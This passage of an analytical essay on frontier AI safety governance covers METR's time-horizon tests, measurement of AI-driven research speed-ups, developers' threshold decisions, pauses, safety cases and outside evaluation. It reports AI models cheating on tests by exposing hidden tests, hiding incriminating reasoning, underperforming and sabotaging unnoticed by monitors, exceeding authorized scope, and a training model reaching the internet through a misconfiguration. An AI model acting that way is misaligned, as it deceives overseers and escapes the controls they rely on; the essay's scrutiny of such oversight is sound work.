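2. Have skilled people do the tasks and record how long they take. Estimate the time for tasks that nobody has completed.
3. Have the model attempt each task several times, and record its success rate.
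4. Fit a falling curve to the results, with human time on one axis and the model's chance of success on the other.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Heron's 50% time horizon was six hours. If *b* is 1, Heron succeeds at 33% of twelve-hour tasks and 20% of 24-hour tasks. It succeeds at 80% of tasks that take an hour and a half, so its 80% time horizon is a quarter of its 50% one.

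These hours measure how difficult a task is. Heron might finish a six-hour task in ten minutes, or spend a whole day on it and fail.

### When the tasks became too short

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks. If a model still passes most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50% only at task lengths beyond the data. For example, a model that passes 60% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of 24 hours if *b* is 1, but 36 hours if *b* is 0.5, and METR would need longer tasks to tell which is right.

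METR (2026) had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to get a better score. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold.

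Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. To see why the scoring matters so much, suppose Heron attempts twenty long tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails the other six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers leave those tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks in the first case and longer in the other two.

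None of these methods measures how Heron would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure gives a reasonable lower estimate, but a developer making a rule-out argument should assume that the model could have solved at least some of those tasks honestly. It would be better to close the loopholes and run the tests again. METR also thinks the prompts used in a test can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change of wording could alter the measured time horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same.

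The tests have not caught up since. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is a serious problem for the forum post's proposal to halt development when a model's time horizon reaches two months. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than twenty times the time horizon at which METR stopped trusting its figures.

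METR has also used tasks closer to AI research. It had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The first question is about the model's ability, but answering the second requires evidence from inside the company, which no set of tasks can provide.

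### Surveys, shares of work and trials

The simplest evidence from inside a company is what its employees say. wunan, on the forum LessWrong, cites an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2 times and a mean above 3. By October 2026, staff using the company's most capable internal model thought they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

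People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a controlled trial that METR published in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The error in the programmers' estimates is more relevant, because a better model doesn't make its users better at judging how long the work would have taken without it.

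Trials like this are the best way to establish cause, but they have become harder to run. Volunteers must give up AI on some tasks, which fewer people may want to do as the tools improve. The trials also measure how long individual tasks take, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns the progress of a whole company.

Companies also report how much of the work their models do. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI claims that its agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

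The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up the work. If Claude writes 80% of the code, total output has risen fivefold if people still write as much as before, but it hasn't risen at all if Claude has only taken over code that people used to write. Even a fivefold rise may include much code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that a jump in code output overstates how much more research gets done, because coding is only part of the job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same work takes 55% as long, so output rises to about 1.8 times its old level. Even instant coding would only double output. That limit rises as AI takes over the other half of the job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

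| Evidence | Recent result | Who measures it | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 11.3 to over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) | METR | No payment, but depends on developers for early access |
| Staff estimates | About 12 times as productive | Anthropic's staff, questioned for METR's study | Employees are judging their own work and their employer's product |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Mixed |
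| Agent work per human day | 3 days | OpenAI | Mixed |
| Controlled trial | 19% slower (early 2025) | METR | No direct commercial interest |

The companies have mixed interests in reporting a large speed-up, which impresses investors but may also put a model over a threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. The share sale and the call to slow down both gave it reasons to report fast progress, while the obligations attached to its threshold gave it a reason to report slower progress. An outsider can't safely correct reported speed-ups for bias without knowing which motive was stronger.

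### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure the overall rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

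METR based its main estimate on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
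| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is lower when all developers' models are included, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

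The estimate depends on models the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, says the figure rose from about 1.7 in a recent system card to 1.9 once METR added the newest internal models. An outsider using only released models might miss part of the acceleration. Index scores also have no natural unit. If ten points at the top of the scale represent a smaller improvement than ten points lower down, gaining twice as many points a year doesn't mean twice as much progress.

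Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messy. In data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, task lengths are much shorter than in forecasts based on benchmarks. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. This is good evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of job one can hand over. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published enough detail.

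### Who or what caused it

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Checking this requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI, just by hiring people, buying chips and finding better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

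That guess implies that AI raised the rate of progress by a factor of only about 1.6. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so the rate without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one. Anthropic requires double the rate compared with two baselines, the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen without significant help from AI. The company was still well short of doubling if the first baseline means this year's progress without AI, but very close to it if the baseline means a continuation of the old trend.

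Deliberate delays complicate the estimate further. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. A developer that makes no progress for six weeks of a year loses about 12% of that year's total, enough to turn a rate of 2.1 into one below 2. The tools would be no less powerful, but the observed rate would suggest that the threshold was further away. (Other work continues during such a delay, so the real loss would be smaller.)

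A developer could learn more about the cause of a speed-up by giving each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. Differences between the teams would show the effect of the newest model better than a survey would. They wouldn't show the effect of AI as a whole, because every team would already have the older models.

### Anthropic's determinations

Anthropic's older threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that confidently ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. This was sensible, since the company took a precaution without having to resolve the question.

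Its first Risk Report, later that month, relied on private test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, framing and coarse questions, and criticised the argument because it did not address the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

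The August Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate slightly below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

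In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. The best argument for its reading is that the threshold was meant to detect more than one fast year. It requires progress at twice the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations, and a trend that seems likely to accelerate further. The interval around METR's later estimate extends down to 1.5, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. If AI caused only part of the speed-up, its contribution was even smaller.

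The case against rests on the words "observe or expect", which meant that Anthropic didn't have to measure a doubling before treating the threshold as met. The link to automation also needed only to be plausible. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress. Based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A threshold meant to give early warning loses most of its value if the company waits for a statistically secure result.

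The second argument seems a better guide to action, even if the first is right about the measurements. An estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is a poor basis for telling the public "not yet". It would have been more accurate to say that the rate was close to 2 and might already be above it, and better to make a precautionary designation.

In November, Anthropic changed its position and announced that it had met the threshold, although it had just judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not. The threshold's wording allows both conclusions because "expect" refers to future models and the acceleration condition concerns the company's rate of progress rather than the ability of any one model.

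Readers can't check most of the evidence for these claims. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That danger is real, but it depends on what is revealed. A breakdown of how much of the uncertainty comes from the index, the choice of baseline and the guess about AI's contribution would help readers without explaining how to train a better model.

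### OpenAI's research intern

In April 2025, OpenAI made its first determination under the current framework, that o3 and o4-mini were below High in self-improvement. The status of its newest models is less clear. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, but it doesn't appear to have announced a High self-improvement rating for Astra or any other model. The lack of an announcement is not evidence that Astra is below High.

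On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This sounds close to the mid-career assistant in the High threshold. If agents do three days' work for every day a researcher works, each researcher has something like three assistants.

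OpenAI could reply that an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. A good engineer would need less help, and three days of an agent's work may be worth less than three days of a person's. Both replies are reasonable, but OpenAI could measure both differences. It could have researchers compare the agents' work with that of experienced engineers, without telling them which was which, and subtract the time people spend on supervision.

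Outside evidence would be especially useful here. According to the forum post, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. A High rating in this category would add little to OpenAI's obligations, because the only safeguard it requires is security at the High standard, which the company's framework already demands for models rated High in cybersecurity or biology. The rating is mainly meant to ensure that OpenAI has made significant progress on its safety research, operations and security before a model reaches Critical. At that point, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

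## From results to a decision to train, release or hold back

Even with test results, someone has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough and then accept or refuse the risk that remains. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people who work for the company normally make that decision.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report on test results and a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists each way a planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, evidence that those safeguards work and an estimate of the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews both reports and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

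The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI wants it to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the group's members are themselves OpenAI leaders. A board committee oversees the decisions. When OpenAI introduced the framework in December 2023, it said the board could reverse those decisions.

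At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report, collect criticism from colleagues and send both to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the criticism and the decision afterwards.

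At Anthropic, a decision needs approval from above the chief executive only if it rests largely on marginal risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, so that officer may be the one who decides whether the approval is needed.

Google DeepMind's process is harder to follow from outside. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google named three councils as examples, two of them within Google DeepMind, but joined them with "and/or", so it's unclear which council makes the final decision or whether one can overrule another.

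OpenAI's group judges whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, while Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Weighing benefits is more honest because every release involves some risk, but it also means that a company can justify releasing a more dangerous model if it is more useful. Everyone bears that risk, even though much of the benefit goes to the company and its customers.

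Employees may be the best internal check. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

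A precautionary designation lets a developer apply safeguards to a model while still gathering evidence on whether it needs them. The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, and few companies would hold back a finished model that long to find out. Once a company has decided to apply the safeguards, its staff also have less reason to explain away a worrying result.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the safeguards cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the expected harm if it is dangerous and unprotected, *r* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The designation is worth making if

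$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose the safeguards cost $40 million and would prevent 80% of the $2 billion in harm expected if the model is dangerous. The developer should then apply them if the chance of danger is above 2.5%. In the earlier example of a proxy test with poor elicitation, a model that passed still had a 6.5% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should apply the safeguards even after a pass.

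Besides costing money, filters block legitimate work, and people who defend networks or study viruses are the most likely to run into them. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long term. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

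Precaution can also make determinations less informative. Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models have crossed its threshold for known weapons, so readers won't learn from the next designation whether the new model is more dangerous than the last. Developers that never have to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold may stop building tests that could show it. They should therefore publish their estimate of *p* with the designation, and a date by which they expect to know more.

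A precautionary designation is far more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level, where the framework calls for a halt to development, than at High, where the company may already have most of the safeguards. Under an intermediate rule, models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical need additional safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release them.

### Testing safeguards against a standard

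Under OpenAI's framework, staff identify the ways the harm could happen and pick a safeguard for each. They then decide how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough. They need to set that pass mark because without it a test can't show that a safeguard is inadequate.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Harmful requests got past Astra about one-fifth as often as they got past Sol. The announcement gave no pass mark, so readers could not tell whether Astra was protected well enough.

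A refusal rate for single prompts is also a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, someone who makes twenty independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, though other layers of protection may stop some of those attempts. Attackers work over many messages and sessions, and OpenAI has tried to make its safeguards better at using context from several conversations.

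A better test would simulate a whole attack campaign. The developer would give a red team a harmful goal, several accounts and a few weeks, then record how far the team gets, how much work that takes, and whether the monitors catch it first. The pass mark could be that no team reaches the goal within 200 hours. The developer would have to repeat the test as attackers improved.

Testing the layers together also matters, because separate tests don't show whether the layers miss the same requests. Suppose a model's refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.5% get through both. If half of the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, 5% get through both, ten times as many.

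Anthropic has promised filters at least as robust as its original ones, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. This is a useful minimum, but a filter that stops old attacks as well as before can still do worse against new ones. A more demanding goal is for Anthropic's red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic can check this by comparing what each group finds in the same model.

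A company can change a standard around the time it has to meet it. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the threat from novices requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. The argument is good for this threat model, but readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's security would have met the earlier wording, which the company could have stated in a sentence.

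Safeguards against a misaligned model are even harder to test, because the monitors can miss what the model hides. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra underperformed without being noticed when testers told it to, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors.

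The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitors notice. If Sol misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 tasks and the monitors caught 16 cases, while Astra misbehaved in 16 and they caught eight, the flags would halve although misbehaviour had fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and Astra also did better in other alignment tests. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI could plant a known number of violations in the records and check how many its monitors find.

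### A safety case for Heron

A safety case uses such *evidence* to support each step of an *argument* for a *claim* about a particular use of a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts a system as safe enough if it doesn't pose unacceptable risk. The developer or a regulator must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge the case.

Suppose Heron's developer wants to sell the model to 200 security firms. It claims that the expected number of successful attacks on water utilities by extortionists using Heron is below 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years.

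| Argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Few gangs can get an account | Testers sent 60 fake applications, and staff approved 3 | Real criminals might buy access from a customer |
| Monitoring stops most gangs that do | Red teams tried 40 attacks, and staff stopped 36 | Real attackers may be more patient |
| Heron usually fails if nobody stops it | It took over the practice network in 2 of 10 runs | Better elicitation might raise its success rate |
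| Thieves can't take the weights | An outside team spent a month trying and failed | An employee might help them |

If 20 gangs apply each year, one gets an account (5% of 20). Monitoring misses 10% of attacks and Heron succeeds in 20% of those, so the expected number of successful attacks is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 a year. That is below the limit of 0.05, so the claim seems to hold.

The safety case is useful because it reveals weak points in the calculation. One is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. A gang that fools the people who check applications may also be better at fooling the monitors. If monitoring stops only half of such gangs, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, twice the limit. Another weak point is Heron's success rate, which is uncertain. At 51%, the top of its 95% interval, the original calculation would give slightly more than the limit.

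People who assess aircraft and power stations have long experience of how safety cases go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the foundations of AI safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. Its own example starts from two hazardous events, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims) and dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and pairs the safety case with a risk assessment. Starting from hazards is good practice because a developer that starts from the tests it already has may write a convincing case about the dangers it can measure and miss a worse one.

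The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a recently completed safety case, but the official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it had missed the danger. The people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

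An AI developer can make the same mistake, since its staff know which answer would allow the release. One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the strongest case that the system is unsafe, and to give both documents to the people who decide.

### What OpenAI had specified before Astra

The framework's strongest commitment is to halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* notes that Astra was the first model to trigger the tougher requirements.

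| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Described new rules for isolation and monitoring, some still being put in place | Largest training run on hold; many other workloads paused |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run after putting new requirements in place | Continued to hold back some smaller experiments |
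| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Same smaller experiments on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra | – |

OpenAI can reasonably claim that it had specified safeguards before the formal determination. By 18 August it required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model. It had designed its network controls so that a single breach wouldn't give a model access to the internet. It also expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary was false.

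In its announcements, OpenAI described the kinds of control it used but not how well each had to work for a Critical model, and three months later it still hadn't updated the framework. It announced the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, so outsiders had no chance to compare the safeguards with a published requirement first.

The timing is also open to criticism. The halt applies when a model reaches Critical, regardless of when its developer announces it. If the versions of Astra in use in early August were already Critical, OpenAI continued some of its development while still working out the requirements. OpenAI probably could not have known for certain on 7 August that they were Critical, and it paused only the work that fell short of its stricter controls. Read strictly, the framework would have required either a complete halt or a published Critical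 standard.

The public record doesn't show that OpenAI kept the framework's promise as written, even though the company announced a two-week pause in training on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it paused after the Hugging Face incident, to strengthen its research systems. The company clearly slowed down and made real sacrifices, but the framework promised more than a slowdown.

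### Another pause and a withheld model

Despite the new controls, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. The largest run had restarted only 23 days earlier. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IThome (2026). Writing down a requirement, as the Critical clause demands, evidently doesn't ensure that the systems meet it.

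OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This is good evidence that the company will act on a bad result, because it gave up a planned product when competitors had not promised to wait. The reported problem was how the model tended to behave rather than what it was able to do, so OpenAI's capability thresholds alone would not have caught it.

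OpenAI's staged reviews, described on 18 November, require decisions well before release. During research, when staff know least about a model's tendencies, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape the isolation. During internal use, staff can give the model access to the wider internet, code and company systems, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well.

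OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2 of the framework, the group reviews every covered model before release. The November wording does not make clear whether the group must also approve a model's move into internal use. Internal use should have a firm rule, because a model with access to the company's code could do serious damage before anyone considers releasing it.

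日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, staff first have to notice the problem and decide whether to stop the model. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those limits still apply, a model could continue for about an hour before staff give the instruction to stop it.

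### Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which had applied whatever its competitors did. The company replaced it with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

Anthropic argued that the change was needed because of a collective action problem, in which every developer would benefit if all acted together but one acting alone may lose. The danger to the world depends on what all frontier developers do. If a careful company stopped, others would still build dangerous models, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose some of its influence over policy and its access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen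 but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics object that a promise to stop is valuable only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt the company. Employees may have joined Anthropic, and governments may have trusted it, partly because of that promise. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might carry on, so that is a weak reason for abandoning the promise just as models approached the levels at which it might apply. Anthropic did at least change the policy openly, before it faced a situation where it would have had to break the promise.

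Another objection is that the new commitments are too loose to check. An outsider could compare the old lists of controls with what the company had in place. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to lower goals simply because it has missed them. Earlier versions also had vague terms, but they clearly specified what would happen if the safeguards were inadequate.

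Some conditional commitments remain, and they apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning that they cross its threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
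- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but neither condition for its commitment is likely to hold. OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern makes it hard to show that no competitor is close. It is even harder to show that every competitor is careful, because one secretive company could release Anthropic from the commitment. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing strong enough evidence, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

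The same logic can make the collective action problem worse, because no company has to go first if each waits for proof that all the others will be careful. Anthropic has said since April that it may pause even when neither condition holds, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This leaves Anthropic free to pause, but competitors cannot rely on it doing so.

The collective action argument is strongest against an indefinite pause and much weaker against a short one. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer and more of it for 11 days in September, without waiting for anyone else. Those pauses suggest that Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to stop for, say, 60 days whenever it couldn't make a strong safety argument, though they don't show that a company could withstand a year-long pause. A 60-day pause would have given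 regulators and competitors time to respond while limiting Anthropic's losses.

### Two clauses on marginal risk

Under its own framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards in one area, such as biology, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed the other developer's release | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead |
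| What it allows | Weaker safeguards than OpenAI would otherwise require | Continuing despite the high overall risk |
| Limits | No meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's | No minimum level of safeguards in the clause |
| What the company must disclose | That it has made the change, and information to support its comparison | Competitors' models and safeguards, their role in the decision, the benefits, and its efforts to warn the public and promote regulation |
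| Extra approval | None stated in the clause | Board and Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

The main advantage of OpenAI's clause is that it sets a minimum for safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful competitor. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and a competitor releasing a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. The requirement not to raise overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI would be judging its own effect on risk, in a world the competitor had already made more dangerous.

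OpenAI may also be able to use the marginal risk argument without invoking the clause. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. If the group found weaker safeguards sufficient because a competitor's model was already available, OpenAI could say that it hadn't adjusted its requirements and so had nothing to acknowledge. Anthropic's clause is harder to avoid this way because it requires extra disclosure whenever the company relies even partly on marginal risk.

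Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk other developers have already created. OpenAI would do well to make the same promise, and Anthropic to set a minimum level of safeguards in advance that does not depend on what the worst competitor does.

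## How outsiders can check a developer's judgement

A developer chooses its own tests, interprets its thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so outsiders have good reason to want a second opinion. Outsiders can check a developer's judgement in at least six ways, which are used to answer different questions, though companies and journalists tend to call any of them an "evaluation" or an "audit".

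| Check | Access needed | Time | Main skill | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tests before release | The model, ideally without refusals | One to several weeks | Designing tests and eliciting ability | How the company uses the results |
| Review of the unredacted report | The full report and answers from staff | About a month | Weighing evidence and arguments | Whether the company left something out |
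| Audit of procedures | Dated records and test versions | Weeks, once a year | Auditing, with some knowledge of AI testing | Whether the procedures make anyone safer |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal tools, data and employees | Months | Independent research | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Investigation after an incident | Logs and the people involved | Days to months | Reconstructing what happened | How many incidents nobody noticed |
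| Grading of public documents | None | Days | Careful reading | Whether the documents are true |

The times are rough, and mostly reflect the cases below.

### Testing a model before release

Outside tests are better at overturning a developer's rule-out argument than at confirming one. Heron's developer, for example, recorded two successes in ten runs. If an outside tester got five, Heron would be over its indicative threshold and the rule-out argument would fail. If the tester got none, that would add little, because outsiders usually have less time than the developer and know the model less well.

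Testers have known about these limits since the first such exercises. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested early versions of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats ARC's warning that, to judge the model reliably, it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. It also describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots.

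Access has since improved. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final candidates for release. It said it works with the British and American government institutes, among others. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and hacking, and let the testers use their own methods.

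Outside evaluators still have little time to test models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with earlier models and expected that more elicitation would raise o3's scores. METR also said that testing before release was not enough to manage risk by itself.

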